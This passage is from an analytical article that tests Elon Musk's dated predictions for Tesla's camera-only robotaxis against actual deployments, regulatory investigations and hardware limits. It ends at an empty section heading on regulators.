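# Camera-only self-driving at fleet scale: the claims, the deployments, and how to check one against the other

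## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Camera-only self-driving, also called vision-only driving, is automated driving that uses cameras, without lidar or radar, to sense the road. Its main developer is Tesla, the American electric-car maker run by Elon Musk. For about a decade, Musk has said that this approach will make very large numbers of cars driverless almost at once, because Tesla has already sold the cars and they need only the software. On an October 2025 earnings call, transcribed by AlphaStreet, he said that millions of existing Teslas would "with a software update become full self-driving cars". Tesla's ride-hailing service, Robotaxi, now carries passengers with no employee in the car in parts of Texas and Florida.

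In July 2025, a month after that service opened in Austin, Musk told investors that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that the forecast depended on regulators' approval and on Tesla proving its safety. Someone in Houston could check such a claim for a single trip by opening the app, seeing whether home and office are both inside the service map, ordering a car and looking at who is sitting in the front. Checking it for half the country requires records of how many cars a state has authorized, how many the public has seen carrying riders, who supervises them, how far they drive, how many people live inside the map, and what crashes the company has reported.

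The newest version of the claim is wider and harder to check. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he was 99% confident that driverless operation would work "everywhere on Earth next year", as worded by Ehsan (2026) in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*. He added that availability would depend on regulators, according to trend's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026), a report from the Austrian news agency APA. The 2025 forecast was about service, so it could be checked by whether people could order a ride by the stated date. That test doesn't settle the 2026 forecast, which is about capability, because a car may be capable of driving itself in a country that does not yet allow anyone to ride in it.

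Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that companies face fewer restrictions there than in other states, so regulation explains less of any shortfall there. If the software works everywhere, Tesla's service area in Texas should expand toward the whole state, and any limit on that expansion is probably due to Tesla's own caution or its supply of cars, depots and staff.

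### Cameras, radar and lidar

A camera is cheap and captures color, lettering, lane paint and brake lights. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from an object's apparent size, its shift between frames or between overlapping cameras, and patterns that a neural network has learned from earlier driving. Glare, darkness, fog and a dirty lens remove information from the picture.

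Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. The change in the echo's frequency also gives the speed at which an object is approaching or receding. Radar works in the dark and through fog, but its picture is coarse, and older automotive units have trouble telling a stopped car from a sign or bridge near it. Lidar times laser pulses instead. The distance is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time, so a pulse that returns after 400 nanoseconds has hit something 60 meters away. A lidar unit repeats this many thousands of times a second to build a three-dimensional map of points, and it works by day or night. Heavy rain and fog weaken lidar, and it adds to the price of the car.

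The technical dispute is whether distances inferred from images are reliable enough that a car doesn't need measured ones. Tesla's robotaxis rely on eight cameras. According to *trend*, many experts and rivals think cameras alone are not dependable enough in poor visibility.

Waymo, Google's sister company, uses cameras, radar and lidar together. It is the main comparison for Tesla because it is the clear market leader, with more than 500,000 rides a week in about a dozen US cities, according to trend. The comparison shows what a large driverless service looks like, but a lead for either company would not by itself show what lidar contributes, because Waymo also differs from Tesla in its vehicles, its choice of cities and its many more years of testing.

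Some other developers rely on cameras too. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, began dropping lidar from new models in late 2024 and announced camera-based robotaxis in November 2025, with trials planned for 2026. Wayve, a London company, builds driving software that learns largely from camera video but can also use radar and lidar. Nissan has announced a driver-assistance system for its 2027 fiscal year that combines Wayve's software with both radar and lidar.

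### Level 2, Level 4 and the geofence

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Most of the argument about Tesla depends on the difference between Level 2 and Level 4.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the human is still driving. SAE International's one-page public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), states, "You must constantly supervise these support features." The driver must also be ready to take over with or without a warning, according to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group.

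At Level 4 the system does all of the driving within set conditions and does not operate outside them. It never requires a person to take over, so if something goes wrong it must reach a safe stop by itself. The chart's example is a local driverless taxi, in which pedals and a steering wheel are optional. At Level 3 the car also drives itself, but it may prompt the human to take over. Level 5 is Level 4 without the limits on place and conditions.

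These levels describe what the designers intended, but they are easily misread as performance grades. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind the chart, the level depends on which feature is engaged at the time and what role the design gives the human. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is negligent but is still the driver. The same Tesla Model Y can therefore be at Level 2 with its owner and at Level 4 in a taxi fleet. A month without needing the owner's help does not make a car Level 4. It is evidence that the software is good, but it is little help in estimating how rare the remaining errors are or predicting what happens when one occurs and nobody is there to catch it.

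The set conditions of a Level 4 service normally include a geofence, the mapped boundary outside which the service does not operate. Tesla's driverless service and Waymo's both have one. A company can therefore list a city as a market while serving only part of it. The conditions may also cover weather, hours or types of road. "Everywhere on Earth", taken literally, would come close to Level 5, although software could work in every country and still not drive in a blizzard.

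### A product for drivers and a service for riders

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is Tesla's driver-assistance product. Customers pay for the software in their own cars, decide where to use it, and remain responsible for the driving. The name has caused enough trouble that Tesla sells the product in China under a name meaning "Tesla assisted driving", according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a National Business Daily report on the December shareholder meeting.

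A robotaxi service sells trips. The company chooses the streets and hours, cleans and charges the cars, and sends help when one gets stuck. Tesla is refitting service centers in Austin, Dallas, Orlando and Fort Lauderdale for its taxi fleet, according to Ehsan. Musk told shareholders it would be dangerous to give the public the tools for recovering stuck cars remotely. A customer's car with perfect software would still lack this support, which is one reason the number of Teslas on the road is a weak guide to the number that could soon work as taxis.

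### Three fleets that are easy to confuse

Customers' cars running FSD (Supervised) are by far the largest group. Tesla reported 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions for the second quarter of 2026, against 9.7 million vehicles delivered in its history. 刘 reports that the number of paying users had reached 1.7 million by the December meeting. All of these cars need a licensed driver who watches the road. Tesla now aims to let customers' cars run driverless in the second quarter of 2027, but only if they join the Robotaxi fleet and stay inside its zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). This plan is narrower than the "software update" described on the 2025 earnings call.

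Some robotaxis carry an employee. When the Austin service opened, each car had one in the passenger seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the employee sits in the driver's seat because, according to Electrek, California does not allow Tesla to offer autonomous taxi rides to the public. That was still the arrangement in autumn 2026. If the person at the wheel has to supervise, the ride is Level 2 by SAE's definition, whatever name appears in the app.

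Driverless robotaxis have no employee in the car and no human driving it. Tesla calls them "unsupervised", which means only that no safety monitor is aboard. Staff elsewhere may still be watching or advising. The predictions were about this fleet, which is the newest and has driven the fewest miles.

Combining supervised and driverless miles can overstate driverless travel several times over. In July 2026 Tesla reported 2.5 million paid robotaxi miles, 380,000 of them without a safety monitor in the car, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. The driverless share was about 15%, so treating the total as driverless travel would overstate it more than sixfold. On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not tell whether the total included supervised rides or testing before the service opened. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026),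 an article on the Chinese portal Sina, describes the same 10 million miles as driverless and attributes the figure to Tesla's robotaxi safety report. Until Tesla publishes a breakdown, it is safest to treat the figure as an upper limit on driverless travel.

Tesla counts robotaxis and FSD subscriptions separately when setting Musk's pay. The package that shareholders approved in November 2025 has one target of 1 million robotaxis in operation and another of 10 million active FSD subscriptions, as Kothari notes.

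### The Cybercab

Until September 2026, Tesla's robotaxis were Model Ys, ordinary five-seat cars with a steering wheel. Tesla designed the Cybercab for driverless work. It has two seats, automatic butterfly doors, and no steering wheel, pedals, side mirrors or rear window. Like the Model Y, it senses the road with cameras alone. Its computer is a modified version of the one in Tesla's recent cars and is not available to customers, so the Cybercab's performance is only indirect evidence of what the cars already sold can do.

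The Cybercab's lack of manual controls also makes a count of Cybercabs more informative than a count of Model Ys. A Model Y in the robotaxi fleet may have an employee ready to take the wheel, and a count of the cars does not show how many do. Nobody can drive a Cybercab normally from inside, although an employee could still ride along, and Austin's firefighters have trained to move a stalled one using its touchscreen.

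The design has also led to a dispute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Federal rules in principle require a brake pedal, but a manufacturer can get an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles without manual controls. According to trend, Tesla did not apply for an exemption and instead certified the Cybercab itself as meeting the standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification on the day the Cybercab entered service.

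According to 刘, Tesla has begun inviting customers to buy Cybercabs for personal use, from $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving software, and planned to sell a small number in December 2026. A private Cybercab would be customer-owned but driverless, so it would not fit neatly into any of the three fleets. It would also be useless outside the geofence, because it has no controls for its owner to drive it with. Ehsan reports that Musk expects Tesla to keep the vast majority of Cybercabs.

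### A short chronology

- April 2019: at an investor event called Autonomy Day, Musk predicts a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020.
- 22 June 2025: Tesla opens its Robotaxi service in Austin to invited riders, using a small number of Model Ys with a safety monitor in the passenger seat.
- 22 January 2026: Tesla starts to carry riders in some Austin cars without a monitor. The injury and airbag figures in its robotaxi safety report, as 新浪汽车 relays them, begin on this date.
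- 28 May 2026: the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' register of automated vehicles has 42 from Tesla.
- 3 September 2026: the Cybercab enters service in Austin.
- Early December 2026: Tesla runs driverless robotaxis in eight cities, five in Texas and three in Florida, with Cybercabs in Austin and Dallas and a Miami start set for 10 December. Texas has registered 1,958 Tesla robotaxis as of 4 December, while Robotaxi Tracker, a site that relies partly on public sightings, has logged just over 1,300 across all of Tesla's markets. Customers' own cars still need a supervising driver.

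## Why camera-only driving was expected to scale quickly

Tesla's expectation of a sudden change depends on a chain of five claims:

1. Cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car.
2. People drive by sight, so video contains what a driver needs to know.
3. Millions of customers' cars supply training examples, including events too rare for a small test fleet to meet.
4. One neural network trained on those examples learns to drive anywhere, without a detailed map of each city.
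5. A software update can therefore make the cars already on the road driverless.

The forecasts jump from a few dozen cars to millions because this argument has no intermediate stage. A company that adds sensors to each car and surveys each city pays for both again whenever it expands, while Tesla would pay mainly for the software. But the claims depend on one another, so one failure can hold back millions of cars at once.

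Cameras are cheap, but the price gap between them and lidar has narrowed. When Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in April 2019, a unit typically cost thousands of dollars. Chinese suppliers now sell automotive lidar for a few hundred dollars or less, so cost is now a weaker reason for leaving it out.

### From video to steering

Early versions of FSD used neural networks to mark lanes, vehicles and open space in the video, and hand-written code to choose a path. With version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced most of that code with a single network that turns video into driving commands, a design engineers call end-to-end. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, described the design in a talk at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025.

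In Elluswamy's example, the network receives 30 seconds of recent video from seven cameras, each producing 36 five-megapixel frames a second. That video contains about 1.5 billion patches of 5 by 5 pixels (7 × 36 × 30 × 5,000,000 / 25). The network also receives sound, a navigation route, and the car's speed and motion. Elluswamy put the total at roughly 2 billion pieces of input.

The network compresses all this into a learned representation of the scene, made up of sets of numbers. These numbers combine the camera views and keep information over time, so the network can still account for a cyclist who passes behind a van. Nobody specifies what each number means, but engineers can train extra outputs that turn the representation into something readable, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space, and use them to investigate odd behavior.

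The network then plans a path and turns it into the next steering and acceleration commands. The car carries these out, and the calculation repeats with new frames many times a second.

Elluswamy defended this design by arguing that driving is full of trade-offs that are hard to write down as rules. For example, a driver who meets a large puddle on a quiet road may sensibly swing into the oncoming lane, but not if a truck is coming. He also acknowledged that a network with billions of inputs and two outputs can easily learn coincidences in its training data instead of causes. Tesla's remedy is to train on a great deal of varied data, which customers' cars can supply.

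### What customers' cars contribute

Much of the training is imitation. Engineers feed the network recorded video, compare its proposed path with the one a good human driver took, and adjust the network to shrink the difference. The network soon learns little more from ordinary driving, so Tesla programs customers' cars to save clips when triggered by unusual events, such as a hard stop or a mismatch between the software's plan and the driver's action. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in a 2021 talk that his team had used 221 such triggers while preparing to drive without radar. Engineers add the useful clips to the training set, retrain the network, test it against the previous version and send it out to the cars, which collect the next round of clips.

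The fleet's size is an advantage. In a post on X, Tesla said that its cars worldwide drive a combined half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 206 million miles a day, so an event that happens once in 100 million miles would occur about twice a day. A test fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take about 500 days to encounter one.

Tesla concluded in the same post that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". That does not follow, because a car has to detect that something unusual happened and save the clip, engineers have to find it among millions, and retraining has to fix the error without causing new ones elsewhere. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, the road-safety regulator NHTSA asked Tesla to justify the post and other public statements. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions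 in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla has also told the regulator that limits in its data and labeling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. Crash reporting and training are different tasks, but both depend on finding a few relevant seconds in a very large amount of data.

Human driving data also contains few examples of how to recover from the software's own mistakes, because good drivers rarely get into the situations those mistakes create. A small error can take the car somewhere its training data barely covers, where the next error is likely to be larger. Clips of drivers taking over from the software help, and so does simulation, where the network can make mistakes and practice recovering from them.

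Research from Waymo, Tesla's main rival, provides evidence that scale helps. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that the performance of models trained on 500,000 hours of driving improved as a power law of the computing used. The models predicted and planned movements but did not have to interpret raw video, so the result covers only part of Tesla's problem. Under a power law, each further improvement of the same size also takes more computing than the last. If error fell in proportion to *C*^(−0.1), where *C* is computing and the exponent is only an illustration, halving the error would take 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much computing.

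### Whether Tesla maps cities before it opens them

The claim for Tesla's approach is that the car does not need a high-definition map, a survey that records lanes, curbs, signs and signals to within centimeters. Tesla's network does receive a navigation route, so "no maps" is too strong a description. Waymo makes high-definition maps of a city before it opens service there, and its cars compare their sensor data with the map.

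The best evidence for Tesla's claim is FSD (Supervised), which customers use on ordinary roads across the United States, including many places where Tesla runs no taxis. The software can evidently drive on streets that nobody has prepared for it. But a driver is there to catch its mistakes, which would have to be far rarer in a driverless service.

Tesla prepares for its taxi service locally. Employees tested cars in Austin before the service opened there in 2025, and Tesla chose which streets to include. People also photographed Tesla test cars carrying lidar in the city. Engineers can use lidar to check distances estimated from camera images or to build a map, and a photograph does not show which. Public evidence therefore shows that Tesla tests cars and selects streets locally, but not whether it makes detailed maps of the kind Waymo uses.

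The distinction may matter less for the forecasts than it seems, because a city that needs months of test driving opens slowly even if nobody maps it. Tesla's plan to keep customers' driverless cars inside its Robotaxi zones suggests that it does not yet trust the software equally everywhere. A better test would be for Tesla to open a city without testing there first, or to publish how often drivers take over inside and outside its zones.

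### Glare, fog and dust

People drive by sight, but they also turn their heads, lower a visor and slow down when they can't see, and they still crash in glare. Darkness is easier for a camera to handle than fog, dust or direct sun, because headlights and longer exposures help. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the lens, so even good software has less information to work with. Direct sun can saturate a pixel, which then can't register any brighter light.

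Tesla told investors in April 2025 that it had solved the glare problem with "direct photon-counting". Judging by the name, the network reads the sensor's raw brightness values before the usual processing turns them into a picture for people. This can preserve detail that the processing would discard, but it would not restore a saturated pixel or remove dust in front of the lens.

NHTSA has been investigating how FSD performs in such conditions since 17 October 2024, when it opened a preliminary evaluation based on four crashes. In one of them, in November 2023, a Model Y driving in sun glare with FSD engaged hit and killed a 71-year-old woman who had left her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic after an earlier crash. Tesla settled her family's lawsuit in June 2026, according to *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

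On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. The agency had identified nine crashes by then. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the preliminary stage.

The investigation is mainly about whether FSD's degradation detection system detects when the cameras' view is poor and warns the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal Arizona crash to the regulator.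 According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In its July letter, NHTSA asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asked which cars have photon counting and requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had to respond by 12 August 2026 or seek more time, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. As of early December, the investigation appears to be still open, and NHTSA has announced no recall.

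These nine crashes show a failure that matters more in a driverless car. A late warning leaves a human driver little time to react, but a driverless car has nobody to warn, so its software has to recognize the problem early enough to slow down or stop. The crashes do not show how often today's robotaxis fail, because they involved customers' cars, some with software that Tesla has since replaced. Estimating a failure rate would also require the number of miles driven in similar conditions.

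### The case for a second sensor, and Tesla's reply

A second kind of sensor helps most when it fails at different times from the first. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar, so glare should rarely cause both to fail. Suppose that cameras miss a stopped truck once in 10,000 encounters and lidar misses it once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss it once in 10 million encounters. If instead lidar misses half of the trucks that the cameras miss, perhaps because thick fog affects both, then both miss it once in 20,000 encounters, which is only twice as good as cameras alone.

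Disagreement between sensors is also useful, because when radar detects an object and the camera does not, the car has a reason to slow down. A camera-only car can compare overlapping views and successive frames, but the same glare or dust may degrade all of them.

Tesla began dropping radar in 2021. Its engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays reporting by Electrek. Musk later admitted in a private message that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available. 凤凰网 notes that such radar is now common, which weakens his reason.

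Tesla replies that cameras already capture enough information and that the hard part is interpreting it. Elluswamy repeated in July 2026 that cameras suffice. Musk has gone further, arguing that extra sensors make a car less safe because the software must decide which to trust when they disagree. Tesla had this problem with its old radar. Karpathy showed in his 2021 talk how radar returns from a bridge could make a car brake for no reason. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it brakes for the false alarms of both, and needless braking can cause a rear-end crash.

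That is a good argument against a poor radar or a crude way of combining sensors. It is less convincing against better ones, since Waymo runs a large driverless service with cameras, radar and lidar together. But Waymo's success doesn't prove that lidar is necessary. Driverless Teslas now carry riders too, so cameras alone are enough for some streets and some weather. People still disagree about how rare the failures are in bad conditions, and whether better software can make them rare enough without a second kind of sensor.

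### Hardware 3

The promised software update has already failed for about 4 million cars, roughly two-fifths of those Tesla has delivered. Tesla built them between 2019 and early 2023 with a computer called Hardware 3 (HW3), according to Quartz (2026). Tesla told buyers that every car had "all the hardware needed for full self-driving" and charged up to $15,000 for the FSD software, according to Electrek (2026). Some HW3 owners did not buy the software.

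On Tesla's earnings call in April 2026, Musk admitted that HW3 cannot support driverless operation. He called memory bandwidth the "chokepoint" (quoted in the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*) and said HW3 had one-eighth the bandwidth of its successor, Hardware 4 (AI4).

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory. A large network does not fit in the chip's small internal store, so the computer must fetch much of it again on every run. Fetching a whole network of *W* gigabytes *f* times a second requires a bandwidth of at least *W* × *f* gigabytes a second. Tesla's published figures were 68 gigabytes a second for an HW3 chip and 224 for AI4. At 36 runs a second, those rates would allow networks of at most 1.9 and 6.2 gigabytes. These are rough ceilings, because video and intermediate results also use bandwidth.

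AI4's published bandwidth is about three times HW3's, not eight times. When an owner asked about the discrepancy at the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk blamed an outside supplier's component in the HW3 chip's network controller and said it looked like a hardware defect, according to 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). One-eighth of AI4's bandwidth would be about 28 gigabytes a second, or about 40% of what Tesla advertised for HW3, and would cut the ceiling in the example to 0.8 gigabytes. Musk did not name the supplier or say when Tesla found the fault.

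Tesla had previously said that autonomy needed more computing power than it expected. Musk's explanation, that the chip never met its specification, is different and probably more awkward for a company that sold the chip as sufficient. It is also incomplete, because it does not show that an HW3 chip that met its specification would have been enough. Such a chip would still have had less than a third of AI4's bandwidth.

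Tesla has kept changing its remedies. In April Musk offered people who had bought FSD either a discounted trade-in for a car with AI4 or an upgrade of their existing car, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability* (2026). The upgrade would replace both the cameras and the computer, and Musk proposed doing the work at "microfactories" in major cities. Meanwhile, Tesla has offered a reduced version of its software, FSD v14 Lite, for older cars. In August some owners reported that a new update was overheating their cars' computers, according to Karlsson (2026), in *Rapporter*.

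By October owners still had no schedule. Before Tesla's third-quarter earnings call, shareholders voted online on questions for management, including one about when HW3 owners would learn whether they could upgrade for free. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that this question ranked fifth, backed by holders of 652,900 shares, but that Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked ones. No analyst raised the subject either. On the same call Elluswamy said that the robotaxis' software would reach customers' cars with FSD v15, the release tied to Tesla's target of the second quarter of 2027. In December Musk again raised the prospect of a discount on a new car for FSD buyers, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026).

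On 16 October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California pursue class actions over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The judges found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. That reasoning doesn't settle whether the statement was true.

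Electrek sees the same pattern starting with AI4, which already has one revised version on sale and another due in 2027. A newer computer does not prove the older one inadequate, and Tesla might want room for larger networks. But HW3 shows why the number of cars sold is a poor forecast of how many can become driverless. Nobody can be sure how much computing unsupervised driving needs until a car has done it, and Tesla sold these cars years before it had one that could drive unsupervised.

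### Why the speed of deployment cannot settle the dispute

The growth of Tesla's Texas fleet in autumn 2026 is weak evidence for cameras, just as Waymo's lead is weak evidence for lidar. Permit rules can slow a company's expansion however well its cars drive, as California's do for Tesla. A company short of depots, chargers or recovery staff will also expand slowly, even with excellent software.

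Rollout speed also depends on how much risk a company accepts and how much money it has, so two companies with equally good software could launch a year apart. Tesla builds its own cars and can add them to its fleet quickly, while Waymo buys cars from other manufacturers and fits its sensors to them. A fast rollout could therefore reflect better software, a bigger budget or a greater tolerance for crashes.

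A fair test would change the sensors and keep everything else the same. Tesla came close to running one when it removed radar in 2021. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its validation work in reduced visibility from before and after that change, and for the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. If they become public, they will be better evidence of whether cameras are enough than any count of cars or cities.

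## The dated predictions and how they came out

To check a forecast, you need to know how many cars, cities or people it covers, where they are, who supervises the cars, what the deadline is and what conditions apply. Musk usually gives a number and a date but is often vague about the rest, and most arguments about whether he was right begin with those vague parts.

If a prediction can be read in several ways, it is fair to start with the most generous reading that would still matter to someone waiting for a driverless ride. Musk often says "probably", and one miss does not refute a forecast hedged that way, but a long run of misses shows that the word means little.

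### The April 2019 forecast, worked through

At Tesla's Autonomy Day on 22 April 2019, Musk told investors that "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis". Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes the remark and gives his timetable. Musk expected the software to have all its features by the end of 2019. He expected Tesla to be confident by the second quarter of 2020 that people in the car did not need to touch the wheel or look out of the window, and he expected regulators in at least some places to begin approving this by the end of that year.

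The forecast breaks down as follows:

- Quantity: more than a million, although the unit is unclear. Dennin's quotation is about robotaxis, while Bloomberg News' *Musk* (2019) describes a million Teslas "fully capable of driving themselves". In the remarks quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019), Musk moves from one to the other as if they were the same.
- Place: anywhere. Musk said he did not expect approval in every jurisdiction.
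- Supervision: none.
- Date: Musk said a year, then a year and three months, then "next year for sure". The most generous deadline is 31 December 2020.
- Condition: approval in at least some jurisdictions.

The condition was met, because Texas had allowed cars without a human driver since 2017 and Florida since 2019, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Tesla had no driverless taxis at the end of that year. It first carried riders without an employee aboard in January 2026, in some of its Austin cars, more than five years after the latest possible deadline.

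The forecast was still wrong if it meant a million cars able to drive themselves, because every Tesla on the road in 2020 needed an attentive driver. It was correct only as a count of cars sold with cameras and a computer that Tesla described as sufficient for self-driving. Tesla had sold more than a million of these by the end of 2020, but it has since admitted that the computer was not good enough.

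If regulators were only going to start approving driverless cars near the end of 2020, a million robotaxis could not have been carrying passengers by the middle of that year. Musk probably meant a million cars that were ready and waiting for permission, which is a much smaller claim than "robotaxis on the road" suggests.

### The fleet-scale claims

In April 2025, two months before the Austin service opened, Musk told investors that the number of driverless Teslas would follow an S-curve, according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. He said the curve's slope in any given month was hard to predict, but that the vast majority of Tesla's cars would eventually drive themselves.

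The targets for 2025 shrank as the deadline approached. In July, Musk spoke of reaching half the US population by December, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Tesla profits slide 16%, despite Elon Musk's pivot back to his companies* (2025). By October, the December target was eight to 10 metropolitan areas, according to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In a podcast interview at the end of that month, he gave fleet sizes for the Bay Area and Austin. In January 2026, he repeated the national claim with a lower minimum and a deadline one year later, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026).

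| Made | Wording | Source | Due | Outcome as of 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis" | Dennin | End of 2020, with approval in some places | Missed. Tesla had no driverless taxis. |
| April 2025 | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously in the second half of next year" | Rev | End of 2026, unless regulators block it | 26 days left. The driverless fleet is a few thousand cars at most. |
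| July 2025 | "autonomous ride hailing in probably half the population of the U.S." | Michigan Public | End of 2025, subject to approvals | Missed. Tesla served two areas, with employees aboard. |
| October 2025 | "about eight to 10 metro areas by the end of the year" | AlphaStreet | End of 2025, subject to approvals | Missed. Tesla served two. |
| October 2025 | Probably 1,000 or more cars in the Bay Area and 500 or more around Austin (paraphrase) | Podcast interview | End of 2025 | Missed. In late January Musk put the two areas together at "well over 500". |
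| January 2026 | "somewhere between a quarter and half of the United States" | MarketBeat | End of 2026, subject to approvals | 26 days left. Tesla has driverless service in parts of two states. |
| January 2026 | "dozens of major cities by the end of the year" | MarketBeat | End of 2026 | 26 days left. Tesla has eight cities. |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year" | Lambert | Mid-2027 | Not yet due. Tesla plans to allow it only inside Robotaxi zones. |
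| December 2026 | Driverless operation working "everywhere on Earth next year" | Ehsan's wording | End of 2027 | Not yet due. The claim is about capability, not service. |

Tesla's 2025 robotaxi rollout fell short of the predictions by a wide margin. CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* reported that 0% of Americans had access to truly autonomous Tesla rides that December. Tesla was carrying riders in Austin and the San Francisco area, but with an employee in the car in both places.

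Musk gave the fleet figure on the January 2026 call. According to Climateer Invest's *Tesla (TSLA) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), which reposts a Motley Fool summary, he added that the number was doubling every month. If he meant that the pace would last, that was also a forecast. Ten doublings would have turned 500 cars into 512,000 by late November. Texas, where most of Tesla's driverless cities are, had registered 1,958 Tesla robotaxis by 4 December.

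### The claims due on 31 December 2026

These forecasts have not expired, but Tesla's current schedule leaves no practical way to meet the largest one, which calls for "millions" of cars, meaning at least two million. Tesla could reach that number only by making customers' cars driverless, which it now plans to start doing around the second quarter of 2027.

Customers' subscriptions cannot make up the shortfall. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to FSD (Supervised) at the end of September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Tencent article on Tesla's third-quarter results. That is fewer than two million, and all of them are supervised. 苏 also reports that Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometers in total by then, or about one mile for each of two million cars.

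"A quarter to half of the United States" could refer to states, land or people. Texas and Florida are two of 50 states, with about 9% of the country's area and 16% of its population. The forecast would fall short by all three measures even if Tesla served every address in both states, which it does not come close to doing. To reach "dozens" of cities, meaning at least 24, Tesla would have to start service in 16 more by New Year's Eve.

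Musk made another prediction with the same deadline in July 2025, when he said that owners would "confidently" be able to add their cars to Tesla's fleet at some point in 2026. The new date for customers' cars means that this won't happen in 2026 either, unless Tesla changes its plans in the next few weeks.

### What Tesla did deliver

Tesla has a better record with initial launches. In January 2025 Musk promised a paid, unsupervised service in Austin in June, and Tesla opened a service there on 22 June. Fortune had reported in April that Tesla planned to start with 10 to 20 cars, and about 10 were running a month after the launch (Hetzner, 2025, *‘Elon is gambling’*). Tesla met the date and came close to the planned number of cars, but the service still had supervision. In April Musk had described paid rides "with no one in the car", but at the launch every car had a safety monitor in the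 passenger seat.

He also said in April 2025 that a Model Y would drive itself from the factory to a customer later that year. One did so in late June, traveling about 15 miles to the buyer's apartment complex with nobody inside. Tesla then put the ordinary supervised software back on the car.

In October 2025 Musk expected to have no safety drivers in at least parts of Austin by the end of the year. Tesla began carrying riders without a monitor in some cars on 22 January 2026, three weeks late. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that the number of these rides was unclear.

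The Cybercab came close to its schedule too. Musk said in January 2026 that production would start in April, and it did, though very slowly. On the October earnings call he announced that the car would launch in Dallas (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla vehicle demand exceeding production*), and it was operating there by early December.

The record on new cities is more mixed. Morningstar's *Tesla Earnings* reported in January that Tesla planned to expand to seven more US cities in the first half of 2026. By early December, Tesla had driverless service in seven cities besides Austin, but still not in Phoenix or Las Vegas, which had been on its list for the first half of the year.

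Most of these were promises about a first car, a first ride or a handful of cities. Tesla delivered many of them on time or within weeks, though sometimes with more supervision than it had promised. Its big errors were in predicting how quickly a fleet would follow, so a successful launch is weak evidence that the fleet will grow as fast as forecast.

### Whether regulators caused the delay

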